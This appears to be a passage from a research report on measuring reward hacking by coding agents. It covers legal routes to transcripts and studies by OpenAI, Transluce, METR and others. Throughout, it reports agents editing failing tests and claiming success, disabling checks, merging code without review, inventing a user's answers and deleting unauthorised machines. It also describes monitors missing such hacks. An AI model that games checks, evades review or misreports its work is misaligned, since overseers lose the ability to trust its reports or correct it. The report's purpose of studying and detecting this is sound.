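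In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI for "discovery misconduct" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* describes the accusation that OpenAI deleted chat logs and for two years concealed tools that could search its training data and outputs for the publishers' work. The main dispute was still open in November, when Hendrix (2026) wrote in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein would soon consider whether training on copyrighted work is fair use.

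The method would be harder to apply to coding agents. An expert can find a copied article by comparing two texts, but judging an edited test may depend on a pricing rule mentioned earlier in the session. Software that removes names, file paths and figures to protect people could also remove that rule. The sample consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it contains no sessions from the wholesaler's laptop. The protective order also limits what the experts can do with the chats outside the case, so a finding about reward hacking might never become public.

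The case doesn't settle whether the Stored Communications Act covers AI companies either. OpenAI relied mainly on a decision about wiretaps. Stein distinguished that decision because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given OpenAI their data and OpenAI held the logs lawfully.

### The European Commission's powers

Regulators can demand information from AI developers without a lawsuit. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, through its AI Office. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation that developers must keep, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a risk on the scale of the whole EU market (a "systemic risk"), Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and require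 access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

These powers are aimed at the developer's documents and models. "Any other information" might include customers' transcripts that the developer holds, but the Commission would have to show why it needed them, and the developer couldn't produce any it hadn't kept. The power to evaluate models is more promising for verifying reward hacking. The Commission's experts could run the same kind of experiment on a closed model that anyone can run on an open-weight model, without accessing customers' data.

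But they would need a reason connected to the Act, and one wrong price is far less serious than a systemic risk. Still, the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models lists misalignment with human intent as a tendency developers should consider. Frequent test-editing could be evidence of such misalignment, especially if the agent hid it.

The first serious use of the powers concerns hacking. In October, Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies. By December 6, the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations could open that month, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

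Many of these incidents happened during the developers' own tests, so the developers hold the transcripts and no customer's contract prevents them from sharing them. But lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to such tests. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and a company could argue that this covers evaluations of an unreleased model. If that argument succeeds, the Commission will be unable to use the Act to demand the transcripts that developers could most easily provide.

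### Incident reports

Developers also have to tell authorities about certain incidents without waiting for a question. The main rules differ in how bad an incident must be and how quickly the developer must report it:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force, with Commission enforcement since August | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk, such as a death or serious harm to property | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
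| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Broadly the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

A developer can satisfy all three with a written account of what happened. The authority does not routinely receive the underlying transcript under any of them, although an official may ask for more after reading the report. Under the code of practice, however, signatories should keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, far longer than any of the standard contracts would preserve the session.

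California's definition comes closest to covering reward hacking. It includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. It excludes deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. An agent that edits a pricing test and reports "All tests pass" has arguably misled a programmer, but it hasn't deceived the model's developer or materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

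Reporting under these laws also depends on the developer knowing about the incident. The laws don't require developers to store customers' sessions to look for incidents, so a developer whose customers mostly have zero data retention (ZDR) may have less to report than a rival with the same model and a month of logs. An authority comparing their reports could easily conclude, wrongly, that the first developer was safer.

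At the federal level, President Trump's AI task force also told companies in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

### The White House accord

The task force also oversees the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor also assesses them, and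 an independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the task force has since met the companies and set a deadline for hiring the auditors. The deadline is December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the companies have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. As of early December, then, the auditors have not yet produced anything an outsider could judge.

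The accord's wording is broad enough to include reward hacking. Whether an agent does the task or fakes the result is a question of alignment, and "deployment" includes use by customers such as the wholesaler. An auditor who took the accord seriously could ask how the developer would notice if its model started editing tests in customers' projects, and what share of real sessions its monitoring covers. That share might be low for a developer whose largest customers all have zero retention.

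But the auditor's job is to assess the developer's controls, and the accord can't give it permission that the developer lacks. If a contract bars Anthropic from reading a bank's sessions, Anthropic can't give an auditor access to them. The auditor would have to work from the developer's own test runs, its written policies and any logs the contracts allow it to read.

The auditor's independence is also limited. The company hires the auditor, supplies the evidence and receives the report through its board, and the accord as Mascellino describes it doesn't require anyone to publish the report. Financial auditors are also hired by the companies they audit, but they follow legal standards and sign an opinion that investors can read. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

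### What researchers can demand from social networks

The EU has already gone much further with the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets outside researchers study data that these companies would rather not share. It covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them.

A researcher applies to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show that they can protect the data. The project must study systemic risks in the EU or the measures that platforms take against them. If the coordinator in the country where the platform is based approves the project, it sends the platform a binding request. The procedure for non-public data has been fully in operation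 since October 29, 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect.

The researcher gets much of what the White House accord's auditor lacks. A public authority decides who gets access, so the platform can't choose a friendly reviewer. The researcher must also commit to publishing the results free of charge, which prevents the platform from vetoing unfavorable ones. The law provides the purpose for disclosing the data, so the platform can't simply object that its users never agreed to research.

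The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to a request if disclosure would seriously endanger security or confidential information, particularly trade secrets, or if it has no access to the data. If a similar law covered AI agents, developers would frequently use both grounds. A customer's source code is often a trade secret, and under zero retention a developer could truthfully answer that it has no transcripts.

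Article 40 itself won't cover the wholesaler's session, because a coding agent that a company runs through an API is neither a search engine nor a platform that spreads its users' posts to the public, however many people use it. The article covers the data of designated services, and ChatGPT's search feature is large enough to qualify, with about 120 million monthly users in the EU by OpenAI's own count in 2025.

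## What has been measured on real transcripts

Researchers have no general legal right to read business customers' transcripts, so they measure agents' behaviour on transcripts they can already get. Developers study their own staff's sessions and the conversations of users whose settings allow it, while outsiders study sessions that programmers have published. Both groups have found agents cutting corners and misreporting their work, but nobody appears to have published a rate of reward hacking for ordinary company work like the wholesaler's.

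### OpenAI's own staff

OpenAI's most relevant evidence on coding agents comes from its employees' use of Codex. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI cuts off a real session after one of the user's messages and has an unreleased model continue from there. Judge models then search the new ending for misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the results to estimate, before release, how often the model would misbehave in real work.

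Coding agents make this difficult because they run commands and edit files, which would be risky for an untested model to do on live systems. OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the result of each command. The simulator had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and read-only versions of network services. To test how realistic the results were, the researchers showed another model a real ending and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when it had all of them.

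OpenAI randomly sampled roughly 120,000 Codex sessions in which its staff had used GPT-5.4, drawing only from sessions for which it had the full state of the code. It then replayed them with GPT-5.5. OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, though nearly all of the difference was low in severity. To check the method, OpenAI also replayed the sessions with GPT-5.4 and got misalignment rates close to those in the original sessions.

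OpenAI later did the same with GPT-5.6. In the system card, the safety report released with a new model, OpenAI describes actions that users had not asked for, at rates it calls low. In one case from the replayed traffic, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find them under those names, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. This was a serious mistake but not reward hacking, because the model gained no false credit for finishing the task.

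These rates come from sessions run by OpenAI's staff, not its customers. Staff probably know the agent's weaknesses better than customers do, and they give it different work. Outsiders can read the method and the rates, but they can't read the sessions to check whether the judge models classified them correctly.

### Replayed ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's larger study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed account identifiers and personal details first. It left out Temporary Chats, its employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex and any conversation with a file attached. The study would therefore have excluded the wholesaler's session whether the company used default API terms, zero data retention (ZDR) or a cloud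 platform.

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tools. The one closest to the edited test is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. The user may get the right answer but wrongly believe that the model looked something up. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking and says that its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in the study. Williams and colleagues measured it at 35.2 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.4.

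The simulation had predicted 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, which was 21 times too low. Most forecasts were much better, and OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. Where a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. Overall, though, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor would have worked about as well. The simulation beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It is mainly useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

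Outsiders can't recalculate any of this, because OpenAI publishes only totals and statistical comparisons. OpenAI's summary describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers committed to them in advance. The paper adds that they improved the method after GPT-5.4's release, then fixed the forecasts before looking at the real-world measurements. That sequence may well be harmless, but outsiders have only the researchers' account of it.

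The study also gives a good reason to prefer real transcripts to tests. A model may behave well in a test only because it has recognised the test. When asked to tell the two apart, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, but all the runs from OpenAI's reward-hacking tests. In 76% of the reward-hacking runs, a monitor also found the model reasoning about how someone might be checking its work. Replayed conversations largely avoid this problem, since GPT-5.2 took them for evaluations about as often as it did real ones.

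Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also replayed recent production conversations to estimate how often the model would produce disallowed content. Separately, it had judge models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, again only where the user's settings allowed it, and determine whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to break the company's rules for model behaviour. This is a sensible way to find problems that annoy people, but it would miss the edited test, because the wholesaler's programmer read "Fixed. All tests pass" and was presumably satisfied.

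OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get access to this evidence. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a substitute, WildChat, which is a public set of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to publication. OpenAI replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The resulting estimates of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI used its own recent data. Predictions based on WildChat of which of two models would misbehave less were right 64% of the time.

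An outsider could do the same, and wouldn't lose much accuracy by not seeing the model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the judges raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be chance. But WildChat consists of chats with models that are now several generations old, and Williams and colleagues say that agents would need a separate validation. OpenAI also established how accurate the public data was by comparing it with private figures, so an outsider who used WildChat to study another developer's model wouldn't know how far off the estimate might be.

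### Anthropic's studies of use

Anthropic has two lines of work on how people use its models, and neither measures reward hacking. It designed Clio to find patterns in conversations while protecting users' privacy. In a reading note on how the two companies monitor agents, Fu describes Anthropic's tools as a way to group large numbers of long records, then name and summarise the groups. Such grouping could show how much of Claude's work is fixing failing tests, but not necessarily how many of those tests Claude edited, because the wholesaler's session and an honest repair are about the same subject and could easily end up in the same group.

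*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, examines supervision, including how long Claude Code works before it stops and how often it stops of its own accord. Outsiders can at least attempt to compare these figures with public data. *SWE-chat* calculated similar figures from public Claude Code sessions and found broadly the same pattern for length, with half of all turns lasting no more than about 20 seconds. (A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message from the user.) But in the public sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, far less often than Anthropic's study reported.

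The difference could come from the users, the tasks or the way each group defined a stop. To find out, someone would need to apply one definition to both sets of sessions, and only Anthropic could apply it to Anthropic's sessions.

### What Transluce found

Outsiders have also measured misbehaviour directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, covers 8,600 coding-agent sessions, somewhat more than half from SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's internal traffic. The study counts two behaviours. In monitor evasion, an agent weakens a check or review of its work without the user's permission. In overselling, it describes its work to the user more favourably than the transcript supports, for instance by calling something verified when it never ran a test.

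Transluce wrote a rubric for each behaviour. The researchers started with an informal description and some annotated transcripts, had Claude Fable expand them into detailed instructions, and revised the result by hand. They then tried the rubric on 100 random sessions, read cases marked severe, and compared the verdicts with a small set they had labelled themselves. After several rounds, they added GPT-5.6 Sol as a sceptical verifier. For every case marked severe, it had to make the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong, then decide whether the original verdict still held. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and changed the rubric again. Claude Opus 5 was the judge.

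For monitor evasion, the judge had to identify a check that applied to the work, find something the agent did to weaken it, and rule out that the user had knowingly agreed. "Just get it done" did not count as agreement. For overselling, the judge had to list the agent's claims and compare each one with the tool outputs. A false claim still counted if the agent corrected it later, because the user might already have acted on it.

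A case was severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code reaching a live product. If the transcript left this unclear, the judge had to answer no. The results were:

| Sessions | Monitor evasion, all | Monitor evasion, severe | Overselling, all | Overselling, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 14.7% | 1.9% | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own | 0.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

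In one severe case of overselling, a user started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and all 16 questions came back unanswered. The agent made up the answers, recorded them in a file as the user's decisions and saved the file to the project. When the user asked why they hadn't been asked any questions and where the answers had come from, the agent replied that it had effectively invented them all.

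The practical harm was small, since the file was only a planning document and the agent's work hadn't reached the main version of the project. Transluce still rated the case severe because the agent had nothing to base the answers on. Only someone with the transcript could have caught the problem, because the finished file would have looked like a genuine record of a conversation.

In some of the severe evasion cases, agents merged code into the main version of a project without the required review, usually after reasoning that the change was small and the procedure excessive. In another, which resembles the case of the edited test, an agent turned off automatic checks on test files in two directories because that was quicker than fixing the errors.

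Two features of the method lower the severe rates. The verifier checked only cases that the judge had already rated severe, so it could remove false alarms but not add cases the judge had missed. The rule for unclear cases also favours the agent. Transluce doesn't give an error rate for the judge, so correcting for its mistakes would need more labelled sessions.

The 1.9% also depends heavily on one user, who accounted for 41 of the roughly 95 severe evasion cases it implies. Without those 41, the rate would be about 1.1%, or slightly higher after removing that user's other sessions from the total. (Transluce's chart of cases by user adds up to only 76, so it apparently leaves some out.) Transluce suggests that this user had so many cases because the sessions contained explicit rules for code review, which gave the agents more rules to break.

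That explanation makes it hard to compare companies by this rate. An agent can't evade a check that doesn't exist, so a team with no review process would have an evasion rate of zero, even if its agents were just as careless as those of a team with strict rules. A fairer rate would include only sessions that had a check to evade.

The comparison between models is even weaker, because the samples are small and people use different models for different work. Overselling ranged from 62% of 37 sessions with Haiku 4.5 to 17% of 46 sessions with Opus 4.7. Transluce warns against treating these figures as a ranking. Opus 4.6 produced 78% of the SWE-chat sessions in the overselling count, so the overall rate mostly reflects that model, which Anthropic has since replaced several times.

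Some misbehaviour was difficult to judge from transcripts. To establish that an agent never ran a required review, a judge has to check the whole session, and Transluce decided not to measure laziness for similar reasons. Agents often justified skipping a test by saying that it was already failing, but they seldom checked, and without the full code the researchers often couldn't check either. Users sometimes watched an agent bypass a review and kept giving it work, and they may have been glad to skip the review themselves.

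### How much of this is reward hacking

Transluce's rubric for monitor evasion lists editing a failing test instead of fixing the code. It makes an exception for correcting a test that really is wrong, provided that the test can still catch the errors it was meant to catch. Whether the edit in the wholesaler's case counted as evasion would therefore depend on what the transcript showed about the discount.

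The edit could even count as severe. One sign of flagrant conduct in the rubric is making a check report success and then citing that success without a caveat, and "Fixed. All tests pass" comes close to that. But the rubric makes an exception for an agent that seems to have been honestly mistaken about the facts. The edit would probably be severe if the agent had recorded "the test is blocking me, so I'll change it", but might not be if it had recorded "this price looks out of date".

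Other kinds of reward hacking fit less well. An agent that writes code to recognise the £100 order and return 108 hasn't changed the test or weakened any review. The judge might flag it for overselling when it claims to have fixed the problem, but it would then be counted with the many agents that were merely overconfident. Some monitor evasion also isn't reward hacking, because an agent that skips a check out of habit gains nothing if its work would have passed anyway.

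Neither rate therefore estimates reward hacking or gives a safe upper or lower limit for it. Adding the 1.9% and the 1.8% would double-count any session that contains both behaviours. Outsiders cannot run their own rubrics on OpenAI's 1.3 million conversations, but the SWE-chat sessions are public and so are Transluce's rubrics, so another researcher could write a narrower rubric for edited tests and special-cased code and run it on the SWE-chat sessions.

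### Who publishes their sessions

SWE-chat comes from Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University. They collect sessions from programmers who have installed Entire, a free tool that records what a coding agent does and stores the transcript alongside the project's code. Transcripts from public projects are therefore public too. The researchers search GitHub for these projects, download the transcripts and keep those whose licences allow sharing. They use automated tools to remove passwords and personal details before release.

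The data in *SWE-chat* are close to full agent transcripts. According to the paper's current version, they include the model's reasoning for more than 6,600 sessions and, where the coding tool supports it, the transcripts of subagents. Subagent transcripts matter for an audit because the agent handed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of the Claude Code sessions. The researchers can also trace which lines of the finished code the agent wrote and which the human wrote.

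The dataset has roughly tripled since its first release in April 2026. By September it held almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects, with 2 million tool calls. Claude Code's share had fallen from 85% to 69%, and the share of agent-written code that people kept had risen from 44% to 59%. Better agents may explain part of that rise, but how much is unclear because the projects and tools also changed. Transluce appears to have used the first release, since its sample is smaller than that release and the newest model in its results is Opus 4.7. Its rates might be quite different on the September dataset.

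The people in SWE-chat are early adopters of a new tool, Entire, who are comfortable with strangers reading their work. About 16% of the sessions come from the project that makes Entire. The dataset has no private company code, so it leaves out most of the customers whom ZDR protects. SWE-chat suggests that agents might struggle more with a company's undocumented old code, or less with a well-organised internal library, so it isn't obvious whether they would do better or worse on private code.

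The dataset probably also contains too few of the reward hacks that programmers caught, and relatively more of those that they missed or didn't mind. Entire saves a session when the programmer commits code, which records a change in the project's history. If they throw the agent's work away, the transcript never reaches GitHub. If the wholesaler's programmer had worked in public, spotted the 120 and abandoned the session, researchers would never have seen the transcript.

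The researchers calculated how much abandoned sessions could lower their average success score, which a judge model assigned on a scale from 0 to 100. The sessions they have average 73.2. The true share of abandoned sessions is unknown, but if it were 20% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the average would fall to 58.6.

Several other collections of real sessions are public. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 from GitHub in the format of SpecStory, a tool that exports conversations with coding agents as text files. The SpecStory sessions go back to September 2024 and come from 1,441 projects, none of which appear in the SWE-chat part. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from real sessions, credits three more sources: DataClaw, a collection of donated sessions; a set from users of the coding agent Pi; and traces from the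 payments project Hyperswitch. Many other datasets contain agents' runs on set tasks. *SWE-chat* compares itself with ten of them and finds that none includes prompts from real users.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* identifies misalignment by looking for places where programmers objected. Such objections are common, as users in SWE-chat interrupted or pushed back on about half of their prompts. But users can only object to problems they notice, and they don't notice when an agent successfully games a test. For detecting reward hacking, a judge that compares the agent's claims with its actions, as Transluce's does, works better.

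### Why the rates can't be compared

Developers and outsiders agree that most of the misbehaviour they find is minor. OpenAI rated nearly all of GPT-5.5's extra misalignment as low-severity, and in the SWE-chat sessions, mild evasion was almost seven times as common as severe evasion. They also agree that real use reveals behaviour nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking is one example, and the agent that made up 16 answers is arguably another.

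The numbers themselves are another matter. Calculator hacking occurred in 0.035% of GPT-5.4's responses and severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions, which is 54 times as many. A reader could conclude that OpenAI's models are far better behaved than Anthropic's, or that developers' figures hide most of the problem. The studies support neither conclusion, because they differ in nearly every respect:

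| | OpenAI on ChatGPT | OpenAI on its staff | Transluce on SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each rate counts | Single responses | The end of a session, after one user message | Whole sessions |
| Kind of work | Chat, with some tools | Coding | Coding |
| Main models | GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Mostly Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Business customers' private work | Excluded | Excluded | Absent |
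| What an outsider can open | No conversations | No sessions | The sessions and the rubrics |

Much of the difference arises because one rate is per session and the other is per response. SWE-chat's first release had about ten user messages per session. If each session with severe evasion contained only one offending response, the rate per response would be about 0.18%, and the gap would shrink from 54-fold to fivefold. Different definitions could easily account for the rest, since calculator hacking is one narrow trick, while monitor evasion covers many behaviors, from editing tests to skipping reviews.

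The choice of sessions can greatly change the measured rate, even with the same unit, rubrics and judge. Transluce found some form of monitor evasion in 14.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.7% of its own, a 21-fold difference. Its staff may supervise agents more closely, give them easier tasks or have fewer formal checks for an agent to evade. If Transluce had studied only its own sessions, it would have reported no severe evasion. OpenAI's figures for coding agents also come from its own staff, so they could be just as far above or below what its customers experience.

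## What unseen traffic does to an estimate

Every published rate of reward hacking describes sessions that somebody could read. To estimate the rate across all of a model's use, an auditor has to assume something about the other sessions, and that assumption can easily affect the estimate more than anything in the transcripts.

### The widest possible range

Suppose a developer can read 40% of the sessions that use its model and finds reward hacking in 2% of them. (Both numbers are invented.) The readable sessions contribute 40% × 2%, or 0.8 percentage points, to the overall rate. The other 60% contribute nothing if none of them contains a hack, and 60 points if they all do. The overall rate is therefore between 0.8% and 60.8%.

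If an auditor can read a share w of the sessions and the hacking rate in those sessions is r, the overall rate lies between wr and wr + (1 − w). The width of this range is 1 − w, the unread share, so reading the available sessions more carefully doesn't narrow it.

Economists dealt with the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when most people had not been tested. Manski and Molinari (2020) noted in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* that only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested by April 6, so the results alone left a range of possible infection rates more than 99 percentage points wide. They narrowed it by assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which was reasonable because doctors mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been near a known case. With this assumption and some limits on how many infections the tests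 missed, the range became 0.1% to 51.7%.

The equivalent assumption for agents, that hacking is no more common in unread sessions than in readable ones, would narrow the invented range to between 0.8% and 2%. But whether a developer can read a session usually depends on the customer's contract or privacy settings, not on whether something looked wrong, so there is no similar reason to think the readable sessions are the worst ones.

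The wide range is worth calculating, even though nobody seriously expects the true rate to be near 60%. It shows that the transcripts establish only the minimum of 0.8%, and that any maximum below about 60% depends on an assumption about the unseen traffic. An outsider would also have to guess w, since nobody appears to publish a breakdown of use by deployment mode.

### Assuming a factor of three

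A more moderate assumption is that the rate in the unread sessions is within a factor of three of the rate in the others. In the example, the unread rate would be between 0.67% and 6%, and the overall rate between about 1.2% and 4.4%. That range is narrow enough to rule out a rate of 10%, but too wide to rank two models with similar rates. If a rival's readable sessions had a rate of 1%, the same assumptions would put its overall rate between 0.6% and 2.2%, which overlaps with the first model's range.

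The narrower range is less credible because it depends on a stronger assumption. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) similarly narrows its bounds for COVID-19 by limiting how strongly testing could depend on infection, and describes the tighter bounds as less credible. A developer that publishes a plain "2%" for all its traffic makes an even stronger assumption, that the factor is exactly one. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls the use of untenable assumptions to extend a finding "wishful extrapolation".

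The factor of three has some support for chat. Sheahan and Carroll found that simulations based on old public conversations predicted misbehaviour rates in current ChatGPT traffic to within roughly a factor of three on average. But their 95% range extended to a factor of about 11, which would widen the example's range to between 0.9% and 14%. The errors were also about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to agents' work, such as misrepresenting what the model had finished. The real traffic came from people who let OpenAI use their data, so it doesn't show how businesses that refuse might differ.

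A developer could make a better argument by comparing groups within the traffic it can read. If the hacking rate varied less than threefold across industries, programming languages and session lengths, the rate among customers whose traffic it can't read would plausibly differ by no more than that. The existing evidence isn't encouraging, since Transluce's two sources of sessions differed 21-fold in monitor evasion.

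It is hard to guess even whether private work has more hacking or less. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) placed a folder with the solution and the tests inside each of 89 coding tasks, then recorded whether agents opened those files. GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5% of runs with no warning, in 15.9% with a vague warning against exploiting a vulnerability, and in none with an instruction not to open solutions or tests. A bank that writes detailed rules for its agents might therefore have much less hacking than a hobbyist who writes none. But rules don't work equally well on every model. With the vague warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8%.

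Other features of private work could raise the rate. Agents in the same experiment hacked more on harder tasks (those that took models longer on average), and companies may well give their agents longer jobs than volunteers do. Ambiguity matters too. In the *EvilGenie* tests by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, Codex hardcoded answers in four of the nine problems whose tests rejected valid solutions, and in one of the other 145. A company with old, undocumented code probably has many tests like the one for the wholesaler's abolished discount.

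### When the judge is wrong

So far we have assumed the 2% is exact, but in practice it would come from a judge model that makes mistakes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built a dataset called MALT to find out how many mistakes such judges make. It contains 10,919 agent transcripts from software and research tasks. Staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them, including 1,014 that they confirmed were honest and 103 in which a model had reward hacked without being told to.

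METR set its monitors to flag 5% of honest runs by mistake, about as many as it could check by hand during an evaluation. At that setting, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs, and the best figure for reward hacking was 87%. Hiding the agent's reasoning made little difference for reward hacking, though METR had few examples to test this on. The monitors also missed some obvious cases. One agent, asked to make a program faster, slowed the clock that the scoring program used. The monitor gave the run a suspicion score of zero and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations".

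When hacking is rare, these error rates make most flags false and inflate the estimated rate of hacking. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 sessions contain a hack, and the judge catches 85% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest sessions. It flags 170 of the hacks and 490 of the 9,800 honest sessions. Only 170 of its 660 flags, about a quarter, are real, and the raw flag rate is 6.6%, more than three times the true rate of 2%.

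If people can read the flagged sessions, they can remove most of the false alarms. Where no human may read them, as under OpenAI's Private Retention, the auditor has to correct the total instead. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

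The detection rate, or sensitivity, is the share of hacks that the judge catches. The false-positive rate, or one minus the specificity, is the share of honest sessions that the judge wrongly flags. In the example, the formula gives (6.6 − 5) ÷ (85 − 5) = 2%, which is the true hack rate.

It gives the right answer only if the two error rates are right, and the false-positive rate matters far more. The table shows the corrected rate for the same 6.6% of flags under different assumptions about the judge:

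| False-positive rate | If the judge catches 80% | If it catches 85% | If it catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.7% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| 4% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 7% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −0.5% |

The negative rates are impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula produces them whenever the flag rate is below the assumed false-positive rate.

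Few auditors will know a judge's false-positive rate to within a percentage point. If people checked about 1,000 honest sessions, as METR did, and the judge had flagged 5% of them, sampling error would put the true false-positive rate between about 3.7% and 6.3%. The corrected hacking rate would then be between 0.3% and 3.6%. If the auditor could read only 40% of the traffic, and the hacking rate in the rest could be anywhere from a third to three times as high, the range for all traffic would be roughly 0.2% to 8%.

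The formula for the margin of error in Lee and colleagues' paper implies that, at a true hacking rate of 2%, an auditor gets the narrowest range by having people label about 30 honest sessions for every hack. An auditor's instinct would probably be to collect as many examples of hacking as possible instead.

Agreement between model judges is a poor substitute for human labels. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with tempting shortcuts, the judges Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. On 25 mostly difficult cases, each matched the human verdict 19 times. The two judges agreed on 23 of those cases, but the human verdict contradicted both of them in five.

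Transcripts can omit evidence, such as which files the scoring program used. The wholesaler's transcript, for example, would show the edited test but not whether the company's build server ran the edited copy. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) compared a detector that used only transcripts with one that also used records from the machines running the tests. On a small sample, the first was 36% accurate and the second 96%.

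Comparing two models is harder still, because a judge may make different mistakes about each. Suppose model A hacks in 2% of sessions and model B in 1%, but B often edits tests for good reasons, so the judge wrongly flags 7% of B's honest sessions and only 5% of A's. An auditor who used A's error rates for both would estimate 2% for A and 3.5% for B, and would recommend A even though it hacks more often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar reversal in real data. One judge graded one model's answers to biology questions much more accurately than another's, and a correction with shared error rates favoured the wrong model with apparent confidence. An auditor therefore needs human labels for each model, which are hard to get when one of the models runs mostly where nobody may read the sessions.

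### Ten programmers or three hundred sessions

Most formulas for a margin of error assume that sessions are independent. Real sessions come in clusters, because one person tends to reuse the same instructions, project and model. One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases in Transluce's study.

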